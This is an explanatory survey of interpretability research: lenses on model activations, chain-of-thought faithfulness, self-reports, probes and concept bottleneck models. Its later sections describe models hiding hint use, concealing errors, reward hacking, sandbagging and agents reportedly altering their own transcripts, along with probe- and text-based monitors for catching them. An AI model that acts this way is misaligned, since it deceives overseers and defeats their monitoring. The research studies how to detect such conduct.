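The clearest case of several steps occurring in order is an arithmetic problem. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. Solving this step by step requires computing 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49. None of these three results appeared in the J-lens's list in the first third of the layers. They then rose up the list together, but 21 reached the top first, at about 71% of the model's depth. The number 42 followed after about another 8% of the depth, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

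All of this happened at one token, before the model had written anything. To check whether the lens itself had created the order, the researchers copied activations between runs on different problems. Each result had an effect at the depth where the lens had found it. Nanda considers this some of the strongest evidence in the paper, since the same layers were also found using average differences in activations, which were computed without the J-lens.

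The model can do such sums while writing something else. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the calculation did not appear in the written text, but the J-lens at one token inside the word "crookedly" listed *arithmetic*, then *nine*, then *seven*.

Outside attempts to reproduce these results have had mixed success. On Qwen, Nanda's team confirmed the tests with multilingual prompts and typos, but not those with poetry or arithmetic. He says this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, tried a spider prompt on Google's Gemma 3 4B. The J-lens put *spiders* at the top in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed *spider* only from about layer 26. This result confirms the reading on a much smaller model, but not the effect of a swap.

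### Which part of a probe changes the answer

Researchers can also use the J-lens to examine an ordinary concept probe. The vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a sum of enough J-lens directions can reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to sums of a few directions, usually at most 25, each with a positive weight. Any activation or probe direction then splits into a J-space part, which is the closest such sum, and a remainder.

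For 90 questions with an unspoken step, such as one whose clues pointed to China, they built a mean-difference probe for the step from other prompts that implied the same thing. The J-space part typically explained only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. They then swapped one country or animal for another using different parts of the probe:

| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
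| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The last row shows that most of the 28% comes from an indirect effect. Changing the remainder in one layer can lead later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, and holding the J-space part at its original values prevents this. So most of what a probe for China detects does little by itself to change the answer. The truth probe's weights were likewise a poor guide to the features that mattered.

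The comparison somewhat favours the J-space by design. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, point out that we should expect J-lens directions to be influential, because the method selects directions for their effect on what the model says. The result still isn't trivial, because a direction that makes a model say "China" need not make it answer "Beijing" to a question about capitals.

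### The same swap under different questions

If later parts of a model all read a concept from the same direction, the same swap should work whatever the question is. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for *France* with the one for *China* in sentences that asked for the country's capital, language and continent. The model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

The researchers repeated this with four kinds of concept, four questions for each kind and twelve swaps per question, for a total of 192 trials. The answer matched the new concept in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Success varied widely by kind of concept. At ordinary strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked, swaps between months worked some of the time, and swaps between animals rarely did. None of the 48 swaps between number words worked.

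In most failed swaps, the original answer stayed on top. Failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction before the swap. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the number words. In the second case, the failures would come from a fault in the lens, not from how the model reasons.

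### What the model does outside the J-space

At any one token, the J-space part explains no more than about 10% of the variation in activations, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. *J-Space* warns against reading this as 10% of the model's dimensions or of its information. Most of the variation comes from other things, and the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to get an idea of what they are. After they excluded features that simply promote the next token, at most about 15% of the remaining features pointed clearly to a few J-lens words. One feature outside the J-space was for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

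Some of this other information matters a great deal to the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in various languages without naming the language. For a Spanish passage, they swapped *Spanish* for *French* and set four kinds of task:

- Asked for the language, the model said French.
- Asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.
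- Asked to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish.
- Asked whether the passage changed language partway through, it still noticed an inserted French sentence.

The J-lens listed *Spanish* about equally often in all four tasks. The researchers call the first two flexible and the other two automatic. In the flexible tasks, the model has to pass the language on to whatever operation the question requires. However, the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens. The model could still imitate the Spanish words in the passage, which may have made continuing it particularly easy.

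A test with line lengths avoids this problem, because the swap covers every token. A model that continues a text with fixed-width lines has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. Gurnee and colleagues compared this with two questions about the same text, and exchanged every count in the forties for one in the sixties:

| Task | Numbers in the J-lens lists | Before the swap | After the swap |
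|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line in about the right place | The same |
| State the line length | At 20 tokens | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | At more than 20 tokens | F | S |

The pattern held across eleven passages. It also shows that swapping numbers sometimes works, since the count changed as intended when the model needed it to answer a question. For the line breaks, the model used a quantity that never appeared in the J-lens lists, so information can be missing from the lists even when the model has it and is using it.

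Probes and the J-lens can disagree about the same text. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. In this and three similar tests, the J-lens score for the imagined property usually rose by several standard deviations. Probes for the property, with their J-space part removed, moved by about one standard deviation or less, although real examples moved them by three to six. With a sentence in the past tense, however, the tense probe rose by six standard deviations while *past* stayed far down the J-lens list. The probes seem to detect properties of the text itself, while the J-lens seems to detect what the model is ready to put into words.

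### Removing the J-space

If flexible reasoning depends on the J-space, removing the J-space should damage that reasoning but spare routine work. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a band of layers. They kept the direction for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the model could still say its answer. Removing directions across the widest band cut accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It changed most predictions on ordinary text much less.

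They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. It did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, judging grammar, answering multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out and finding an answer in a given passage. It did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 normally does at analogies, translation, summaries, trivia questions, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

This division doesn't match the one between flexible and automatic processing very well. Every task on the unaffected list lets the model choose from a few options or copy from the text, whereas the damaged tasks require it to produce an answer. Performance fell on trivia questions, which often need only one remembered fact, but not on multiple-choice exams, which can require some reasoning. The removal may therefore have hurt the model's ability to produce content as well as its reasoning. The researchers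 acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also suggest defining a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space, but that would make the claim that automatic tasks run without the J-space true by definition.

A comparison within a single task is easier to interpret. On school maths problems, removing the J-space did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. In the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model that answers at once has to carry 21 from layer to layer before doubling it. If it writes "21" down, it can read the number from the text, and each step becomes a short calculation. This is the researchers' interpretation of why the written version relies less on the J-space. It doesn't establish whether the written steps are always the ones that produced the answer.

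The effect of removing a concept also depends on which layers it is removed from. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing *France* from the first part of the J-space layers hardly affected the first task, but made the model fail about five times as often at the second. Removing it from the last part made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. So the same word can have different effects at different depths, and finding it in a J-lens list doesn't show which effect it has.

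### Steps the lens can't name

The J-lens has directions only for concepts that fit into one token. It shows "blackmail" only as *black* and "photosynthesis" as *phot*, so the reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a *template lens*. They collected passages in which a given word would come next, and computed the word's direction with the same formula that Sadeghi and Becker used for directions between the best probe and the mean difference. Replacing *Tchaikovsky* with *Beethoven* using these directions changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but it sometimes showed the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

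*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reports a better result with directions built from the J-lens or a related lens. The test used pairs of fill-in sentences with the same question about different concepts. In five open models, swapping the concepts promoted the other sentence's answer in 28 to 61% of trials, compared with 7 to 28% for the template lens. The success rate was highest in Llama-3.3-70B and lowest in Qwen3.6-27B. Nanda also had trouble with Qwen3.6-27B, so the model, rather than his code, may explain some of his difficulty.

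Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". Nanda's team found that these tokens ranked high after ambiguous text, including crossword clues and lines of verse. Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," but in one example where the team subtracted the directions for these tokens, it listed the health benefits of eggs. The team tried only two hand-picked prompts of each type and considers the finding preliminary. If it holds up, models may represent what they are about to do with a text as well as what the text is about, and much of this would be invisible to the J-lens with an English vocabulary like Claude's.

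A list of words also leaves out how the concepts fit together. *Dog*, *cat* and *chase* could describe either animal chasing the other. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and don't know whether these contain noise or concepts they fail to recognise. The noise in the first third of the layers may arise because the model has nothing to put into words there yet, or because the average Jacobian is too crude to span so many layers.

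The method also needs changes for some newer transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that the standard lens, which is aimed at the final state, failed to give useful readings on two such models. A set of lenses aimed at other points in the computation did give useful readings, and swaps then changed the models' answers as predicted.

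### Is the J-space a global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues take their title from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. It holds that specialised processes in the brain work separately and mostly unconsciously. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited room, which broadcasts it to all these processes. The researchers argue that the J-space plays a similar role in a language model, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

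How closely a model's workspace resembles the brain's matters for reading its reasoning, because if all deliberate reasoning had to pass through one workspace, someone who could read it could follow all of that reasoning. Butlin and colleagues separate three claims. The weakest is that models have some representations that they can report and reason with, and Butlin and colleagues think the evidence for this is strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with common rules for what enters it and how it is then used. They see signs of this but aren't convinced. The strongest claim is that the stream works like the brain's workspace and connects separate specialised modules, which the paper itself says it hasn't shown.

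Limited capacity is one sign of a single stream. About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, but many of them are near-synonyms. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Butlin and colleagues object that the J-lens can't count concepts that have no word in its vocabulary, so the true capacity could be larger.

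Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcomed the comparison but at first found one sign missing. This was *ignition*, in which information either enters the workspace fully or not at all. Anthropic later tested for it by giving the model a blend of two country names. In early layers the activation changed smoothly with the blend, but from about 38% of the model's depth it settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of all-or-nothing behaviour. But the part of the activation outside the J-space also settled, only somewhat later, so ignition doesn't distinguish the J-space very clearly from the rest of the activation.

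They also point out that the brain's workspace keeps information active through loops, while a standard transformer passes each token through its layers only once. The model can partly make up for this by writing tokens and reading them again. Nanda sets aside the comparison with the brain and describes a "working memory" for intermediate results, which the J-lens shows approximately. He expects a concept to have a shared direction there if many parts of the model use it, but perhaps not if one part computes it for just one other. A step used by only one other part could therefore affect the answer without appearing in any J-lens list. Gurnee and colleagues have not yet found the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space, so for now researchers have to test case by case whether a step passes through that space.

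## Do the model's own words agree with what probes find?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. People can also ask a model for a self-report about its own state, such as how confident it is. Both are much easier to read than activations. But models learn to write text that sounds plausible, and a plausible account of a calculation can differ from the calculation the model performed.

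### Hints that the model doesn't mention

The usual test of faithfulness adds a hint to the prompt. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask the question again and add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The researchers then calculate

acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer.

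Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tests 12 open models in a similar way, reports their results. When a hint had apparently changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

These rates depend heavily on the hint, so no single percentage can describe how faithful a model is. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6% of the time, but helpful hints less than 2% of the time. Perhaps it discusses harmful hints more because they conflict with its own working.

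Models can also learn to use hints without mentioning them. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small Gemma model to do this. It answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without them, but never mentioned a hint in its reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that calling a chain of thought unfaithful because it doesn't mention a hint confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A chain of thought must leave things out because it condenses a computation spread over many layers and tokens into a few paragraphs. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

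*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers one explanation of how this could happen. The hint may influence small decisions along the way, without the model choosing an answer first and inventing reasons afterwards. For example, a model that is unsure which of two formulas to use might pick the one that leads to C. Every step it writes then contributes to the answer, and it omits only its reason for choosing that formula. But a reader may need to know that reason, especially if the professor is wrong.

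### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Few real prompts contain planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning on plain factual questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes, and asked each question ten times.

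Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, usually answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, with the correct explanation that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no 63% of the time, with the explanation that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either explanation might seem reasonable alone, but together they suggest that something other than the stated reasons produced the answers.

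A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against this lean.

By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04% (two pairs).

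Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus looks unreliable in one test and almost perfect in the other because the tests count different things. Chen and colleagues checked whether the model mentioned a hint, only in cases where the hint had changed its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues looked at all their pairs and counted only large, systematic contradictions. A model that always gives the same invented reason for the same answer would pass this second test.

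They also found that probes could partly detect the model's lean towards yes or no before it had written any reasoning. This counts against a more innocent explanation they consider, that the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning ends

If a probe can predict a model's final answer long before the chain of thought reaches it, the text after that point may contribute little to the answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* calls this performative chain of thought. How often it happened depended on how hard the task was. Stopping the model once the probe detected an answer cut token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy.

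Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the step where a model appears to commit to an answer internally with the step where it writes that answer. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two matched on only 61.9% of steps.

An early answer doesn't make the later steps false. Someone who checks a sum usually gets the same result but has still checked it. The model might also have changed its answer if the later steps had revealed a mistake. To find out whether a written step matters, researchers have to alter the step or its corresponding activations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts a chain of thought as causal only if its steps have corresponding activations that measurably affect later steps and the answer. It adds that a model may follow several routes to an answer at once and write down only one, so even a causal chain of thought can be incomplete.

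### Can a probe tell when the reasoning is wrong?

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) claims that models detect their own mistakes and conceal them. The researchers had Qwen2.5-3B solve maths problems, then trained a probe on the activation at the last token of each solution to predict whether the answer was wrong. On new problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence predicted errors much less well, with an AUROC of 0.67. Its average confidence rating was 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

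The probe also reached an AUROC of 0.79 after only the first step of a solution. A classifier that counted words in the text of that step scored 0.59, and the researchers interpret the gap as concealment. But the comparison isn't fair, because the activation can include information about the whole problem, which attention brings in from earlier tokens, while the classifier got only the first step. Counting words also can't reveal arithmetic errors. A careful reader with access to the problem might do much better than the classifier.

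A simpler explanation for much of the result is that the probe detects hard problems. Suppose half the problems are easy and the model always solves them, while the other half are too hard and it never does. A probe for difficulty would then have a perfect AUROC, even if the model did not represent whether any particular step was right.

To check for this, the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong ones still scored higher on average, but by only about 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a random wrong solution would score above a random right one about 65% of the time, well below the 95% across different problems. This check used only 18 problems. In DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model, right solutions scored slightly higher, but there were too few problems to conclude much.

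Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. The model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and they picked the one the probe scored as least likely to be wrong. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have given 88%. A probe that mostly detects difficulty would help little here, because all 12 solutions are to the same problem.

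Attempts to correct the reasoning mostly failed too. Removing the error direction during generation raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and stronger steering sometimes lowered it. Asking the model to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points. Blending in activations from a correct solution often lowered accuracy sharply, in one case from 65% to zero.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) made the question easier to study by training a tiny model from scratch on a number game. The model gets six numbers and must combine some of them to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 is a mistake, because the model can then no longer reach 425. Multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75 works. The model can also write a token that takes it back to an earlier position.

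In this game, researchers can calculate exactly whether each position can still lead to the target, so they don't have to wait for the final answer or rely on anyone's judgement of a step. Linear probes predicted success better than chance early in the written search, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. Part of that rise is expected, because by then the text shows how close the model has come.

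But no direction they found reliably improved the model's play. They tried probe directions, mean differences and vectors optimised to make correct final answers more likely. In one set of tests on 256 puzzles, using the mean difference corrected 5 answers and made 4 correct ones wrong, while pushing along probe directions at every attention head corrected 3 and made 7 wrong.

As with Liu's exam questions, the right move differs from case to case, so a fixed push can't supply it. A direction for "this is going well" could be real without containing any information about what to do next. This result comes from a model with only 3 million adjustable numbers, but Yuan and colleagues found a similar result in much larger models.

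### Steering a model to mention a hint

Steering has been more successful at changing what a chain of thought mentions. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti et al., 2026) reported that faithfulness is represented partly linearly in the middle and late layers. Steering restored the missing acknowledgement in up to 46% of unfaithful cases, with side effects below 5%.

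Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how widely this works. Their hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and included a professor's opinion, metadata that looked hidden and an unethical insider tip. They took the mean difference in activations between chains of thought that mentioned the hint and ones that didn't, then added it at every token the model generated.

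In two of the three models, steering had little consistent effect. In the largest, Gemma-3 12B, it worked well on one set of exam questions and only slightly on others. Where steering worked, a vector from one type of hint was about as effective on another type, and so was a vector that the researchers had optimised without naming any specific hint.

A steered model might mention hints more often just because steering makes it rely on them more. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues measured how often the model chose the hinted answer, and how often it did so without mentioning the hint. These are the results for the professor's opinion on the questions where steering worked best:

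| Gemma-3 12B | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the hinted answer | 32% | 35% |
| Mentioned the hint | 62% | 89% |
| Hint unmentioned, among hinted answers | 31% | 5% |

The model used the hint about as often as before but rarely failed to mention it. This is encouraging, although the model could still misdescribe the hint's effect. For example, it could mention the professor's opinion in its chain of thought, write that it is setting it aside, and then follow it. And if the hint had no influence on an answer, mentioning it doesn't make the account more faithful.

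Across the four hints tested on the hardest questions, a better probe didn't mean a larger steering effect. On those questions, probes predicted only weakly whether the chain of thought would mention a hint, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.70.

### Features that follow the words of reasoning

Some researchers have looked for sparse autoencoder features that represent reasoning. They typically compare texts that contain written-out reasoning with texts that don't, and pick the features that are much more active on the reasoning texts. But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, because chains of thought are full of words like "wait", "but" and "let".

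Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether words alone could activate features associated with reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated text with reasoning from text without it. They then inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45 to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

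For features that passed this test, a language model wrote more elaborate counterexamples, which were either texts without reasoning that activated the feature or paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but did not activate it. None of the features met the researchers' standard for a genuine reasoning feature.

The penalty on feature strengths in a sparse autoencoder's training helps explain why, because it favours a signal concentrated in one direction over an equally strong signal spread across many. Suppose an activation contains 1 unit along a direction for "wait", plus a part of length 1 that reflects the reasoning and is spread over 100 other directions, with 0.1 unit in each. If all these directions are at right angles and the penalty λ is 0.4, the best strength for each feature is its original amount minus 0.2, or zero if that would be negative. The feature for "wait" keeps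 a strength of 0.8, and the other 100 fall to zero.

The standard was strict, however. Inserting "wait" into a recipe may suggest that the writer has had second thoughts, so a feature for doubt could reasonably respond to it. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by the strongest effect among several ways of inserting words, which increases the share that appear to depend on vocabulary. Their results are good evidence against labelling a single feature "reasoning" just because it is active on chains of thought, but they don't rule out representations of reasoning, which could be spread over many features.

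### Asking a model to rate a story, and itself

A model's answers can closely match its activations when the question is about a text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) stopped a model after each sentence of a story and asked it to rate the story from 0 to 10 for each of six emotions. The happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole and rose again when he rescued the creatures trapped there.

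The researchers also ran the story through the model without asking it a question. Linear probes on the activations from this run closely predicted the model's ratings, and adding a direction for happiness changed the ratings over the course of the story. The model seems to track a story's mood even when nobody asks about it. But the researchers had trained the probes to predict the model's ratings, so the ratings and probes weren't independent measures of mood.

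In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured eight models with independent probes and also asked the models about themselves. To build a probe for wellbeing, they instructed a model to be happy or sad and compared its activations while it answered neutral questions. They built similar probes for interest, focus and impulsivity. Then they generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each model and, at every turn, asked it to rate itself, for example on how happy it was from 0 to 9. They left these questions and answers out of the continuing conversation.

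Over the ten turns, the models' ratings of their wellbeing, interest and focus rose, while the probe scores for all three fell. The researchers also measured how far a rating rose, in standard deviations, when the probe score was one standard deviation higher. The result depended on when they read the probe:

| Where they read the probe | Association with the rating |
|---|---|
| Over the reply before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
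| At the start of the next ordinary reply | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| At the start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |

Each range covers the four states, averaged over the models. The rating mostly reflects the activation after the question, not the state the question was meant to measure.

Asking the question changed that activation enough to move the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of the next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply moved the score just as far, so any change of subject may have this effect. The researchers also warn that the activation at the start of the answer may already represent the number the model is about to give, which would make the probe and the rating agree for a trivial reason.

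The ratings weren't very specific either. A rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with any of the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A model's rating of itself was associated with its rating of the user nearly as strongly as with its rating of "the assistant". Larger models' ratings distinguished the model from the user somewhat better, but didn't follow the matching probes more specifically.

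All the models had 27 billion parameters or fewer, and they had to answer with a number straight away. A larger model that can reason before it answers might do better.

### Injected concepts

A model's report about its happiness is hard to check because nobody knows what its happiness should be. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed. According to Martorell and Bianchi, frontier models sometimes detected the concept. They also cite a 2026 study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, in which the residual stream showed signs of detection even when the model wrote that it had not noticed the concept. We can tell that those answers were wrong because the researchers had added the concept themselves.

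If researchers add a direction for *ocean*, the model becomes more likely to write "ocean" whatever the question is, so naming the concept doesn't prove that the model detected it. A better test would be to add the direction while the model reads one of two sentences and then ask it which sentence that was, because the *ocean* direction wouldn't obviously make the model more likely to answer "first" than "second".

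Noticing that something is unusual is also different from identifying what it is. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2026 that this kind of introspection is "content-agnostic". If so, a model may correctly report a disturbance and then guess at its content.

### When a probe and a report disagree

Suppose a probe for sadness gives a high score while the model writes that it is fine. The model may have learned to give cheerful answers whatever its activations contain. Or the probe may be responding to a sad story the user told, since probes for emotion also respond to the emotions of characters in a text. The score and the model's answer could also both be right, if the question changed the model's state after the probe was read.

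Steering along the probe's direction can help to decide between these explanations:

- If the report changes as expected, and random pushes of the same size have no such effect, the report depends on something along that direction. The disagreement may then come from timing, or from other influences on the report.
- If the model's behaviour changes but its report doesn't, the direction matters to the model and the report is insensitive to it.
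- If neither changes, the probe may be reading something the model doesn't use, although the push may also have been too weak or at the wrong layer.

Martorell and Bianchi's results mostly fit the first case. A separate model judged that steering changed the tone of replies in the expected direction. Steering also changed the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations. The average rating was 0.9 to 2.1 points higher with the positive push than with the negative one. They compared steering with random directions in only two small models, where four of eight effects were larger than those of all 20 random directions.

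Steering a model towards happiness might also raise its happiness rating only by making high numbers more likely. One could check by applying the same steering and asking the model to rate how *unhappy* it is. If the rating reflects the state, it should fall. Even then, the result would show only that the model can use the direction when it reports its state, not that it does so in ordinary conversation.

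### Catching models that cheat

*Reward hacking* means getting a good score without doing the intended task, for example by rigging the tests a program must pass. Reward hacking is a useful practical case because a monitor can read the model's words, actions or activations, and researchers can often check afterwards what the model did.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examined three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for AI agents. Between 50% and 96% of runs contained reward hacking. Goodfire counts a broad range of behaviour as reward hacking, including copying a remembered solution when the model was supposed to work one out, so these figures don't mean that the models sabotaged the tests in most runs.

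The researchers wrote simple examples of code and took a mean difference in activations to find a direction that could serve as a signal inside the models. They then searched ordinary internet text for passages that scored highly along this direction. One passage described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Another was about an AI that hid information in an image to cheat at its task.

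Neither passage resembles the code the researchers started from, so the direction seems to represent something fairly general about cheating and gaming a measure. This is better evidence than accuracy on more code of the same kind would be. But the passages describe cheating by someone else. A model that reads a warning about cheating in a file could also score high, and a useful monitor has to distinguish that model from one that is cheating.

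Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that language models missed when reading the chain of thought, and that the probes generalised well beyond their training data. It also argues that probes are much cheaper than having a second language model read every run. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these conclusions.

A monitor that catches cases another misses could still be worse overall, because it could miss others or raise more false alarms. A fair comparison counts how many hacks each monitor catches at the same rate of false alarms. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, provides a benchmark for monitors that read text. The best had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking. With false alarms on 5% of honest runs, the best monitors caught 80 to 90%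 of the bad behaviour.

How useful the monitor is depends on how common hacking is. If 10 of 1,000 runs contain a hack, a monitor with these rates would catch eight or nine but also flag about 50 honest runs. If 500 contain one, it would catch 400 to 450 and flag only 25 honest runs. At the hacking rates Goodfire found, almost every alarm would be correct. A developer who had made hacking rare would need a monitor with a much lower rate of false alarms.

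METR also found that access to the chain of thought made little difference for detecting reward hacking, since the hack usually appears in the code the model writes. Access was essential for detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability and may leave no trace in its output. So probes probably add less when cheating is visible in the code. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found this in a small model trained on arithmetic with a faulty checker. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks such as searching the output for particular strings. However, the model had learned only obvious tricks, so the experiment couldn't test probes on subtle ones.

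Even when a probe does better than a language model reading the same text, activations may not be the reason. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared several ways of predicting facts about a model from its chain of thought. On six of nine tasks, the best method was a probe or a simple word-count classifier rather than a language model. The classifier uses only the text, and its advantage comes from training on examples of the specific task, which a language model with a general instruction doesn't get. To show what activations add, researchers should therefore compare a probe with a text classifier trained on the same examples.

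Goodfire's strongest argument for probes is that the text may not be trustworthy. It says some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to alter their own transcripts. A probe reads the activations directly, so editing a transcript afterwards doesn't change its score. But Barez and colleagues warn that deceptive behaviour may still go undetected, and models may come to represent things in ways that resist probing. A low probe score therefore isn't enough to clear a run whose code looks suspicious.

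## Can a model be built to reason in human concepts?

Developers can train a model so that its predictions depend on concepts they named beforehand, instead of probing a finished model. The standard design is the *concept bottleneck model*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020.

### From labelled concepts to an answer

Suppose a model has to predict whether a restaurant review is positive. People label each training review for concepts such as *good food*, *slow service* and *high prices*, as well as for the overall verdict. The first part of the model learns to give each concept a score between 0 and 1. The second part, often a simple weighted sum, predicts the verdict from those scores alone:

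review → concept scores → verdict.

If the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 and the weights are 2, −1 and −1.5, the total is 1.8 − 0.2 − 1.2 = 0.4, which is slightly positive. The −1.2 shows that the prices counted against the restaurant. A user who doesn't care about prices can set that score to 0, which raises the total to 1.6. The second part of the model has only these scores to use, whereas with an ordinary probe we would still have to find out whether the model uses what the probe reads.

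*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) lists Koh's three ways of training the two parts:

- *Independent*: the second part learns from the human labels.
- *Sequential*: the first part learns to predict the labels, then the second part learns from its scores.
- *Joint*: both parts learn at once, so the first part can adjust its scores to help the second.

Joint training can make the verdicts more accurate, but it can also lead the first part to put information into a score beyond what the score's name suggests.

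### When a score contains more than its name

Suppose the first part learns to score *high prices* at 0.91 in positive reviews and 0.93 in negative ones. To a reader, both scores mean "yes", but the second part can tell the verdict from the second decimal. This is called *leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) expresses it as

I(score; answer) > I(true label; answer),

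where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that we can no longer read a leaking score as the probability that the concept is present. Editing the score is also risky, since a user who changes the score for prices may unknowingly change a hidden verdict. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, because the first part can still mark a concept as present where a person wouldn't, if that helps predict the answer.

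One way to test for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training examples, so that they carry no information about the input or the answer, and then retrain the model. If it still predicts well, its scores must contain information that the labels don't. In this test and a related one, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found no sign of leakage in its own design but strong leakage in another, whose last step uses continuous scores.

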